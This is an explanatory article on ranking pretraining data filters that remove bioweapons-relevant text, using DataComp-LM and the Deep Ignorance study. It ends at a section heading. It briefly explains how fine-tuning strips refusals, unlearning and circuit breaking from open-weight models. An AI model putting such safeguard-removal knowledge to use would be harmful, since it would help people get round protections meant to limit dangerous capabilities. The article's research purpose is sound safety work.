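# Using open data-filtering benchmarks to compare filters for hazardous content

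## What are a data-filtering benchmark and a hazard filter?

A data-filtering benchmark is a shared test for methods of choosing a language model's training text. All participants start from the same collection of documents and select a subset. The same model then trains on each subset in the same way, and the filter that yields the best model wins. A hazard filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) that removes text expected to teach a model dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons.

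Data-filtering benchmarks have so far ranked filters by how capable the resulting model is. The main one for language models is DataComp-LM. In principle, the same set-up could rank hazard filters by how much dangerous knowledge they remove from the model and how much of everything else they preserve. Research groups have run parts of that experiment, but none seems to have used such a benchmark to rank hazard filters against each other.

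### From a web crawl to a base model

A language model first learns through pretraining, in which software feeds it an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes pretraining as the stage that takes the most computing power. Most of a model's knowledge also seems to come from pretraining, according to the evidence reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers add that training afterwards, largely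 through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

Much of the corpus begins as a web crawl, in which an automated program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers extract the readable text, remove the duplicates and run filters over the rest. The simplest filters are rules, such as a minimum length or a list of forbidden words. A classifier instead gives each document a score, and the developer picks the threshold that determines which documents to keep. The filter has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it must use little compute on each one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) attributes the imperfection of current filters to this constraint.

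### One document, two filters

A quality filter selects text that should make a model more capable. For example, a page from a first-year microbiology course might explain how a gut pathogen attaches to the intestinal wall and how a vaccine prepares the immune system for it. A quality filter should keep this page because it is well written and full of facts.

A hazard filter aimed at biological weapons might remove the course page. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that uses a list of terms typical of papers on biological threats and flags any page containing two or more of them. "Pathogen" is on the list, so the course page needs only one more listed term to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter removes every flagged page. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a second stage, in which a classifier scores the flagged pages and restores those it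 rates harmless.

Mistakes of this sort are common. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had a recall of 98%, meaning it caught 98% of the target documents, and a precision of 44%, meaning 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The rest of what it flagged was harmless. This was partly deliberate, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to letting hazardous text through.

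The two kinds of filter also succeed in different ways. A good quality filter raises a model's scores, whereas a good hazard filter lowers one narrow set of scores and leaves the others unchanged, so on a leaderboard of general capability it would at best do about as well as no hazard filter. An existing benchmark therefore cannot rank hazard filters without an additional measurement.

### Why developers of open-weight models care

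An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can train the model to refuse requests and add checks, such as classifiers that screen each request and answer. These protections become weak once the weights are public. The checks are separate software, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial for a user who has the model to switch them off. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies once the model is released.

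Refusals are easy to remove because fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves, according to a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues quote. A little more training aimed at the hidden ability then revives it. Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, have also proved fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best of these methods.

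Filtering removes hazardous material before a model can learn from it. As Tse and colleagues put it, a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But a user with the documents and the computing power can still teach the model the missing material, and any user with the relevant text can paste it into the prompt. O'Brien (2026), the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, gave both reasons in the fall of 2026 when warning that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and also worried that the original paper had been too optimistic. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is similarly mixed about filtering for models that process protein sequences. It reports that filtering often takes far more computing power to undo than later safeguards do, but does not necessarily withstand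 fine-tuning.

A hazard filter, then, makes an attacker do more work. Casper and colleagues think no technique can do better, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. If so, developers need to compare filters by how much work each one adds for the attacker and how much useful knowledge it keeps out of the model.

### Why existing results do not line up

Published experiments do not allow that comparison, because they filter different material and measure the effect in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that filtering brought scores on a biology test close to random guessing. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used their own classifier to filter text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% fall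 in accuracy on a harmful-capabilities test, measured relative to the random-guessing baseline. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content, removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. Their main result was a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that the filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing power it takes to restore the lost ability.

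These numbers don't establish which filter is best. The Anthropic filter might be the most thorough and still have modest results because its test was harder or because its corpus contained more of the target material. Even precision depends on how common the target text is in the documents used to measure it, so a classifier with 44% precision on one collection will have a different precision on another.

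It is also uncertain whether filtering works at all in a given case. Casper and colleagues list several successes, but also report that one evaluation found OpenAI's filtering for its open-weight model gpt-oss ineffective. The filter may have been poor, or details of the implementation may have mattered. Outsiders can hardly tell, because release documents often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering used. Developers disclosed even less in 2025. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that co-led the study, states that some model providers reported filtering for safety but none described the method, the amount removed or a precise measure of the effect.

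A fixed recipe removes most of these differences. The recipe is everything about training other than the data: the model's architecture, the code, the settings and the number of tokens. *DataComp* (2023), the forerunner of DataComp-LM, is a benchmark for models that link images with text. Entrants to its filtering track submit a list of the samples they want to use, and they may not change the architecture, the optimizer, the computing budget, the number of training steps or any other detail of training. Any difference between the resulting models therefore comes from the choice of data or from chance variation between training runs.

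O'Brien and colleagues applied the same logic within their own study, which is why they can attribute the missing knowledge to the filter. Because filtering removes documents, a single pass through the filtered corpus would have given the filtered models less training than the unfiltered one, and that alone might have lowered their biology scores. The researchers therefore trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through their data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

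A ranking made with a fixed recipe holds only for that recipe. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares open quality filters on DataComp-LM's collection by the trained model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Looser selections of data could beat the standard filtered ones, but only with a large enough model and long enough training. The ranking of hazard filters might also change as models grow, so an order found on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

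### What to forget and what to keep

The forget domain is the subject matter that a hazard filter should keep out of the model, and the retain domain is everything the model should still learn. The words "forget" and "retain" come from unlearning research, where the distinction can be quite fine-grained. In one of the tests in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the "forget set" and the "retain set" describe the same people, so a method has to erase one attribute of a person and leave another intact. Hazard filtering involves a similar problem with adjacent knowledge, the harmless material close to the forget domain, such as the microbiology page. The problem may be worse in cybersecurity than in biology, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging a model's understanding of defence.

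The third term, proxy domain, means a harmless or less harmful subject that researchers substitute for real weapons knowledge, because they don't want to publish a collection of that knowledge to show that a model lacks it. WMDP-Bio, the biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, has roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that someone would need before attempting anything dangerous but that is not itself unsafe. EleutherAI says this is why it could be relatively open about its data and results.

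Medicine is a more distant stand-in for hazardous content. Rathi and Radford use it, as does *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject. In *DETER*, medicine is the forget domain, biology is the closest part of the retain domain, and general text makes up the rest. Its largest model has about one billion parameters, and the paper does not treat its results as evidence about hazardous capabilities.

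That caution seems justified. Medicine is a huge subject that appears across the web, while weapons-relevant biology is narrow. Casper and colleagues interpret the studies so far as showing that filtering has durable effects when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and weaker effects when it covers a niche topic. A filter could therefore do very well on medicine without its developer learning much about how well it would work on weapons-relevant biology.

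### The proposal

With these terms the idea is easy to state exactly. Organisers publish a pool *P*, the common and largely unfiltered body of documents, together with a fixed recipe *T*. Each entrant supplies a hazard filter *f*, which keeps the part *f*(*P*) of the pool. Training then produces two models:

- the baseline, *M*₀ = *T*(*P*), which has seen the whole pool;
- the filtered model, *M*_f = *T*(*f*(*P*)), which has seen only what the filter kept.

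The first measurement, removal, is how far *M*_f falls below *M*₀ on questions from the forget domain. The second, retention, is how much of *M*₀'s performance *M*_f preserves on the retain domain, including adjacent knowledge. Neither means much alone, because a filter that deletes nothing has perfect retention, and one that deletes every page about science will probably score very well on removal. If the organisers also want a quality filter, so that the models are worth testing, every entrant has to use the same one, or its effects will mix with those of the hazard filters.

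A search of research papers, the web and the news found no such competition as of early December 2026, but there are related projects. *DataComp* fixes the training recipe, but its organisers removed unsafe content from the pool beforehand, so removing it was not part of the contest. The *Data Filtering Challenge for Training Edge Language Models* is a competition between data filters, but it aims to make small models for phones and similar devices better at their tasks. OpenUnlearning is a shared benchmark for unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training. *Forget What Comes Next* notes that the criterion for choosing which saved version of a model to test can change how unlearning methods rank. The same problem could affect a competition between hazard filters.

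*Deep Ignorance* is the closest in substance to a benchmark for hazard filters. It uses text from DataComp-LM and one training recipe, includes an unfiltered baseline, and tests both what filtering removes and what the model retains. However, it compares only a stronger and a weaker version of its own filter design, with no competing designs.

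## How does DataComp-LM compare data filters?

DataComp-LM takes its design from DataComp, a 2023 image-text benchmark in which entrants select the training data and the model stays fixed, the reverse of the usual machine-learning contest. The model was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a selection of data scored well if the CLIP model trained on it did well on 38 image tasks. Researchers still use this set-up. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) tests a new selection method on it, training three models per dataset from different random starting weights to show how much the results vary by chance.

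In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied DataComp's design to text. Their pool has 240 trillion tokens and includes everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, had collected before 2023. They extracted the readable text from each page but did not otherwise filter the pool, so it should still contain any material about dangerous pathogens from the open web. That makes it more suitable for testing hazard filters than DataComp's image collection, which was already free of much unsafe content.

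*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) extended the series to vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The benchmark draws on 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens, and entrants train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and test them on up to 52 tasks. Entrants can change how the data is mixed and formatted as well as filtered. Mixing mattered more than filtering, and models trained on instruction-heavy data improved faster with scale than models trained on caption-heavy data. For plain text, Li and colleagues had found that filtering with a classifier or language model was the key step, so results about filters do not necessarily carry over from one benchmark in the series to another.

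### Choosing a scale

An entrant to DataComp-LM first picks one of five scales. Each has its own model size, training length and random sample of the pool.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | H100-hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412M | 8.2B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469B |
| 1B-1x | 1.4B | 28.8B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64T |
| 3B-1x | 2.8B | 55.9B | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18T |
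| 7B-1x | 6.9B | 138B | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85T |
| 7B-2x | 6.9B | 276B | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7T |

An H100-hour is one hour of use of an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. The label "1x" means about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be close to the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing power, and "2x" means twice that. The project's instructions for entrants, mlfoundations' *DataComp-LM (DCLM)* (2024), contain a slightly different table, with a 1B-5x scale in place of 3B-1x and only 137 billion tokens in the smallest pool.

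At every scale in the table above, the pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on. Li and colleagues limited the pools so that an entrant at the smallest scale couldn't search the largest pool's 15.7 trillion tokens for the best 8 billion. A filter that keeps less than a thousandth of its input might win that way, but it would be useless to a developer who needs trillions of tokens.

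This surplus suits quality filters, which discard most of the web. A hazard filter removes much less. Used alone on the raw pool, it would leave the spam and duplicates in place, and the model would train on roughly one in 57 of the remaining tokens. The model might learn so little that it would have hardly any dangerous knowledge to measure.

DataComp-LM also has partly processed pools, which avoid the problem. The organisers have cleaned these pools with rules and removed duplicates, leaving out only the last step of their own pipeline, a quality classifier. mlfoundations offers the pools to entrants who want to try a different filter for that step. A hazard-filter contest could also start from these pools, but would then need to apply the same quality filter to every entry. This is not yet possible at the smallest scale, because the instructions list no partly processed pool for it. Results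 from these pools also need their own leaderboard, because the documents in them do not exactly match those in the raw pools.

### Two tracks and their rules

The entrant next builds a dataset. In the filtering track, all the text must come from the pool for the chosen scale. In the mixing track, the entrant may add other sources, such as Wikipedia or a private crawl. According to the FAQ on the *DataComp* site, mixing entries must not include test documents or any data that cannot be released publicly, and the organisers may exclude data that does not meet their safety standards.

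The filtering track is the right place to compare hazard filters because everyone starts with the same hazardous text, but it covers only web text. Developers often add scientific papers to their training data, and a model may learn much of its specialised biology from them. A filter that works on web pages could fail on papers, and testing for that would require a common pool that also included papers.

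The filtering rules in Li and colleagues' Appendix C give entrants a lot of freedom. Entrants can write their own processing code, include a document several times to give it more weight, and extract the text from the web pages again if they use the same raw files. They can also use a classifier trained on outside data, which matters for hazard filters because the classifier needs examples of dangerous text to learn from. However, they may not use a model to bring outside text into the dataset under the pretence of, for example, paraphrasing a page from the pool.

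Entrants must then use the organisers' scripts to split the text into tokens, shuffle it, train the model and evaluate it. They submit the results through a pull request, a proposed change to the project's public code. Each entry needs documentation, and the entrant should publish either the dataset or working code that reproduces it. Li and colleagues may accept an entry that provides neither, but they mark it on the leaderboard.

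Publishing the filtered dataset is harmless for a quality filter but a problem for a hazard filter, because the original pool is public and anyone could compare the two to find what was removed. If the hazard filter were the only difference between them, the removed documents would be a ready-made collection of what it classified as dangerous.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

Web pages sometimes contain the questions and answers used to test a model. Removing these pages is called decontamination. Li and colleagues did not decontaminate the pool. They provide a tool that checks data for overlap with the tests, ask entrants to report the results, and tell them to avoid heavily contaminated data. Entrants may use the test questions only for decontamination and evaluation.

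Li and colleagues also checked their dataset for overlap with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They removed every page that contained the last sentence of a question together with one of its answer options, then retrained the model. The retrained model scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% before the removal, so leaked questions do not seem to explain the model's performance.

In a hazard-filter contest, an entrant would be tempted to remove answers to the test's questions from the training data rather than add them. If a filter deleted only the pages with those answers, the model would score badly on the test while still learning the rest of the subject. The rule against using test questions would forbid this, but the organisers could hardly enforce it with a public test such as WMDP-Bio. They would probably need some questions that entrants had never seen.

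### The fixed recipe and the scores

Every entrant at a given scale trains the same Transformer, the standard type of language model, with the same settings. Those settings might favour some datasets, so Li and colleagues varied two of them, the learning rate and weight decay, which govern how training adjusts the model's weights. The datasets stayed in largely the same order.

Training produces a base model, which the entrant tests on 53 tasks without any fine-tuning. These include questions about textbook knowledge, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and some coding. A raw average over such different tasks would be hard to interpret, because someone who guesses gets half the answers right on a two-option test and a quarter on a four-option test. Li and colleagues correct for this with centered accuracy. If a model has accuracy *a* on a task, and guessing would give accuracy *c*,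 then

centered accuracy = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Guessing thus scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

MMLU questions have four options, so *c* is 0.25. mlfoundations lists an accuracy of 38.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the organisers' own filtered dataset. Its centered accuracy is (0.383 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.18. A model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text from the educational web collection FineWeb-Edu, has an accuracy of 26.3%. Its centered accuracy is less than 0.02, which means it is practically guessing. If an unfiltered model scored this close to chance, no hazard filter could show a measurable effect on the test.

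DataComp-LM reports three main scores:

- CORE is the average centered accuracy on 22 tasks that give fairly stable results even for small models.
- EXTENDED is the average centered accuracy on all 53 tasks.
- MMLU is ordinary accuracy, without the correction for guessing. The model sees five worked examples before each question.

Li and colleagues multiply the centered scores by 100, so a CORE score of 30.2 means an average centered accuracy of 0.302.

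These averages are poor at detecting narrow damage. If a filter lowered a model's centered accuracy by 10 points on one CORE task and did not affect the other 21, CORE would fall by less than half a point. A hazard filter that seriously damaged a model's knowledge of ordinary biology could therefore still get a good CORE score. MMLU is more useful because it includes biology, medicine and virology, but organisers would have to report those subjects separately.

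### What the benchmark found about quality filters

Li and colleagues used the benchmark to build DCLM-Baseline. At the 1B-1x scale, they applied seven quality filters to web text they had already cleaned and deduplicated.

| Filter | What it favours | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier | Pages that resemble examples of good text | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages where a language model is confident about the likeliest next words | 29.2 |
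| Perplexity filter | Pages whose wording a small language model can predict | 29.0 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model rates as useful for training | 28.6 |
| None | All of the cleaned text | 27.5 |
| Classifier on BGE embeddings | Pages that resemble good text, judged from a numerical summary of their meaning | 27.2 |
| SemDedup | Pages that do not repeat the meaning of other pages | 27.1 |
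| PageRank | Pages with many links from well-connected pages | 26.1 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no further filtering. For two of them the difference is tiny and could be chance, but choosing pages by their links seems to have done some harm, although it is an intuitive way to find good pages. FastText, which did best, is among the methods in the table that need the least compute. It scores pages by their words and short sequences of words, without a large language model. Few people would have guessed this order, which is the best argument for a benchmark of this kind.

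A fastText classifier learns from positive examples, which show it what to keep, and negative examples, for which DataComp-LM used random web pages. At the 7B-1x scale, DataComp-LM kept the method constant and changed the positive examples. Wikipedia gave a CORE score of 35.7, pages that Reddit users had linked to gave 34.7, and a mixture similar to the one behind GPT-3's filter gave 37.5. The highest score, 41.0, came from a less conventional choice that combined OpenHermes 2.5 (instructions and answers written largely by AI) with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

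The threshold also mattered. Keeping the best-scoring 10% of documents gave the CORE score of 41.0, while keeping 15% gave 39.8 and keeping 20% gave 38.7. On EXTENDED, the 15% threshold was slightly ahead, at 21.5 against 21.4. That difference is probably meaningless, but it shows that when two filters are close, the choice of score can easily change which one ranks higher.

The gap between the best and worst sets of positive examples, 6.3 points, is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods at 1B-1x, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different model sizes. A result for "fastText" is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's training examples and threshold. The same will be true of hazard filters, so a contest should treat each combination of method, examples and threshold as a separate entry.

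DataComp-LM also tested whether people could judge the quality of documents themselves. It had people label several hundred documents and compared their labels with the filters' choices. The filters that agreed best with people did not reliably produce the best models, so human judgment was a weak guide to which text would help.

This matters for hazard filters because developers often evaluate them by how well they agree with expert labels. Experts may be better at recognising dangerous instructions than good training text, which is a vaguer category. But even an accurate label describes only one document, so it can't show whether the model could learn the same facts from a hundred milder pages that the filter left in. Training a model is the direct way to find out.

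Adding well-regarded sources did not always improve scores either. At the 1B-1x scale, DataComp-LM mixed Wikipedia, scientific papers, books and similar material into several web datasets. This raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older filtered crawl, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline. The benefit of extra sources therefore depends on how good the web text already is, and the effect of a hazard filter could likewise depend on the rest of the corpus.

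### Do small models give the right order?

Few research groups can afford to train a model with 7 billion parameters for every filter they want to try, so Li and colleagues checked whether results from smaller models predict those from larger ones. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores of ten ways of preparing data at 7B-1x and the scores of the same ten at each smaller scale. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

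| Smaller scale | Correlation with 7B-1x |
|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 0.838 |
| 1B-1x | 0.956 |
| 3B-1x | 0.982 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 70% for the 400M models and about 91% for the 1B models. The smallest scale is therefore good enough to rule out bad candidates, and 1B-1x ranks candidates fairly reliably as long as they are not too close together.

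These figures cover only ten methods, so a few very good or very bad ones can raise a correlation even if those in the middle change rank. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study enough how results vary between training runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how large a gap between methods ranked next to each other must be to be meaningful. Three seeds per dataset, as used in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, would be a sensible minimum for a contest with close results.

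All four scales in the comparison also use about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas developers usually train for much longer. Li and colleagues trained their final 7B model, which reached 63.7% on MMLU, on 2.6 trillion tokens, or more than 370 per parameter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that looser selections can overtake strict ones when a large model is trained for a long time, and the correlations do not rule that out. They also cover only general capability, so whether small models would rank hazard filters correctly remains untested.

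### Later use, and the place of safety

At the end of 2024, mlfoundations described the leaderboard as regularly updated with entries from the community. Researchers also use parts of the benchmark in their own experiments without needing the leaderboard, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and *Deep Ignorance* did. The pool, processing code and training scripts are public, so a group could reuse them to compare hazard filters without waiting for the organisers to open a new track.

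Li and colleagues say that their first version does not cover safety, fairness or languages other than English, and they hope others will use the testbed to study safety. In Appendix S, they report some related tests that measure bias, toxic language and the copying of existing text. None of these tests measures knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model could pass all three even if it had a great deal of that knowledge.

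Simply adding such a test to the existing 53 would not work. EXTENDED would then average 54 tasks, and a filter that cut centered accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 0.5 to 0 would lower that average by just under one point, even though removing this knowledge is the filter's purpose. Reversing the sign of the new task would raise the filter's score instead, but by so little that an ordinary improvement in reading comprehension could outweigh it.

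## What happened when a hazard filter was tested on DataComp-LM data?

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) is the closest thing so far to a contest between hazard filters. It found that models trained on filtered data scored much lower than the unfiltered model on biology questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, but about as well on general tests. This is good evidence that the filter works, but much weaker evidence about which version of it works best, which a benchmark would have to establish.

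### A word list, then a classifier

The first stage of the study's filter, the blocklist, flags any document with at least two of its 6,178 technical terms. This text search takes little compute to run on all of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents, and it passed 91.58% of them without further checks.

The researchers built the blocklist from two collections of papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio share with registered users, one with 24,453 papers on the proxy subject and the other with 66,360 on general biology. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the proxy papers and then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in the general papers. Even so, a random sample of the final list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells",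 which all appear in plenty of harmless biology.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Training only on scientific papers might have left it unable to catch the same material in other forms, so they added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, as well as web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

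Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the training data took 0.83% of the computing power needed to train one model. About two-thirds of that was used by language models to write and label examples, a step that would not need to be repeated for the next training run.

*Beyond Data Filtering* attributes a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to the study's classifier, but the table published by O'Brien and colleagues gives these figures for the blocklist. Even 44% is probably too high for ordinary web text. Llama labelled about 75,000 DataComp-LM pages that the blocklist had flagged, and by the study's counts it found proxy knowledge in only about 11% of them, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If those pages are typical, the blocklist alone deletes roughly eight harmless pages for every page it is meant to catch. The researchers did not measure the filters'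 accuracy on the full training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

### Two filters and one recipe

The models were trained on 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM text, then on another 50 billion tokens during annealing, a short late stage of pretraining that uses more high-quality and specialised text.

The study's main comparison is between an unfiltered baseline and two filtered models:

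- The Strong Filter uses only the blocklist and deletes every document it flags. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The Weak Filter is identical in pretraining. In annealing, the classifier reviews the flagged documents, and the filter removed only 4.96%. The researchers replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

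All three models trained on the same 550-billion-token budget, which the filtered models reached by repeating a little of their text.

One difference between this recipe and DataComp-LM's is that the text came from a deduplicated version of the finished DataComp-LM dataset, not the raw pool, so every model trained on text that had already passed the same quality filter.

The models also trained for longer, on about 80 tokens per parameter, whereas DataComp-LM's standard scales use 20 or 40. The researchers trained until the baseline reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so that it would have hazardous knowledge for filtering to reduce. They spent the rest of their computing budget on more filtering experiments.

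The researchers added the annealing stage for a similar reason. Half of its text was new DataComp-LM data, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and Flan, a large collection of instructions and answers. They included more science than a comparable open model had used, to raise the baseline's WMDP-Bio score. They included the instructions and answers to familiarize the models with exam-style questions.

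Finally, the models have the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an older open model from EleutherAI. The researchers don't explain this choice, but they trained with EleutherAI's own software, so it was probably convenient. Every model in the study shares the architecture, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it means nobody can place the scores on DataComp-LM's leaderboard.

Even with the longer training, the baseline scored only 43% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio that the study relies on, while OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 58%. The study therefore can't establish how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a model that had learned the subject well.

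### Scores before any further training

A model can answer some WMDP-Bio questions just by comparing the answer options, so the researchers used two corrected versions of the test. The multiple-choice version keeps 868 questions that are harder to guess this way. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and does not show the model the options. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

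The tests of general ability were MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. PIQA covers common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Unfiltered | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 42.97 | 33.99 | 35.37 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
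| MMLU | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 |

On the cloze version, filtering lowered scores nearly to chance. The baseline model scored 11 points above chance, the Weak Filter model less than 2 points above, and the Strong Filter model slightly below. The description "near random" fits only these cloze results. On multiple choice, the baseline scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 or 10 points above, so they kept about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Some of this remaining advantage may be real knowledge, and some may be skill at eliminating implausible options, which the corrected test makes harder but does not rule out.

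Missing knowledge is the most likely cause of the filtered models' lower scores, rather than lack of practice with the exam format. Filtering could have left the models less used to that format by removing exam-style text about biology, so O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline and the Weak Filter model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

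At this point, filtering had no clear lead over safeguards that developers add to a finished model. The study compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on the forbidden subject. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released baseline model, the best version of circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score to 27.42% on multiple choice and 24.44% on cloze. The first score is lower than with either filter, and the second is level with the Strong Filter. Filtering's main advantage appears when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards, because circuit breaking then fails quickly. A contest that measured only the initial loss of knowledge would not show this advantage.

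The general scores barely changed, apart from LAMBADA. The Weak Filter model's average over the four tests was 1.8 points higher than the baseline's, but almost all of that gain comes from LAMBADA. This is weak evidence that the filter improved the model, because LAMBADA scores in this study moved a great deal for reasons unrelated to hazard filtering. The unfiltered model scored 63% before annealing and 47% after it, then gained almost 10 points from the practice with multiple-choice questions. The paper also gives two scores for the annealed baseline, 47.08% and 51.87%, without explaining the difference. A contest would need steadier measures of retention.

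### What else the filters removed

The Weak Filter removed some documents unrelated to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of what it removed from the annealing data, including a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier had reviewed and rejected all three. Non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of mistakes. Translation exercises may have been another, since the researchers trained the classifier only on English.

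Losing one story about oil prices hardly matters because the corpus has many others, but the deleted medical papers are a more serious loss. The sample includes a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of liver disease in hepatitis B patients, and a discussion of how to make amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. Scientific papers and web pages made up most of what the filters removed from the annealing data.

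O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than too much. That conclusion is fair for general ability but less secure for adjacent knowledge, because none of the four general tests covers infectious disease or immunology in depth, and a filter like this would do most of its damage in those subjects.

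To look at biology separately, the researchers divided MMLU into 53 subjects unrelated to the filter and a small biology part made up of the high-school and college courses, and found only minor effects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. The decision is understandable, since a low virology score could mean either that the filter had worked or that it had removed too much. But it leaves the knowledge closest to the forget domain without its own score. A contest would need questions that experts had sorted in advance into what a model should lose and what it should keep.

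### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still understand a text that contains them. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers. They then tested the models on each question alone ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

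The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions but almost as well as the baseline on the open-book ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but this protection also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the proxy papers first.

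This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. A filtered model with a search tool could look up the missing facts if they are publicly available and it finds the right page. The researchers note that the model may then add little, since the user could have run the same search. That argument is weaker when the text is technical and the user needs help understanding it.

The same ability can be useful when the developer keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could train a filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing material.

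The result means that a filter contest can measure removal only with closed-book questions. Open-book questions mostly test reading comprehension, which a good hazard filter should leave intact. They could still help check retention, because a filter that made a model worse at reading a biology abstract would probably have removed too much ordinary biology.

### Which version of the filter won?
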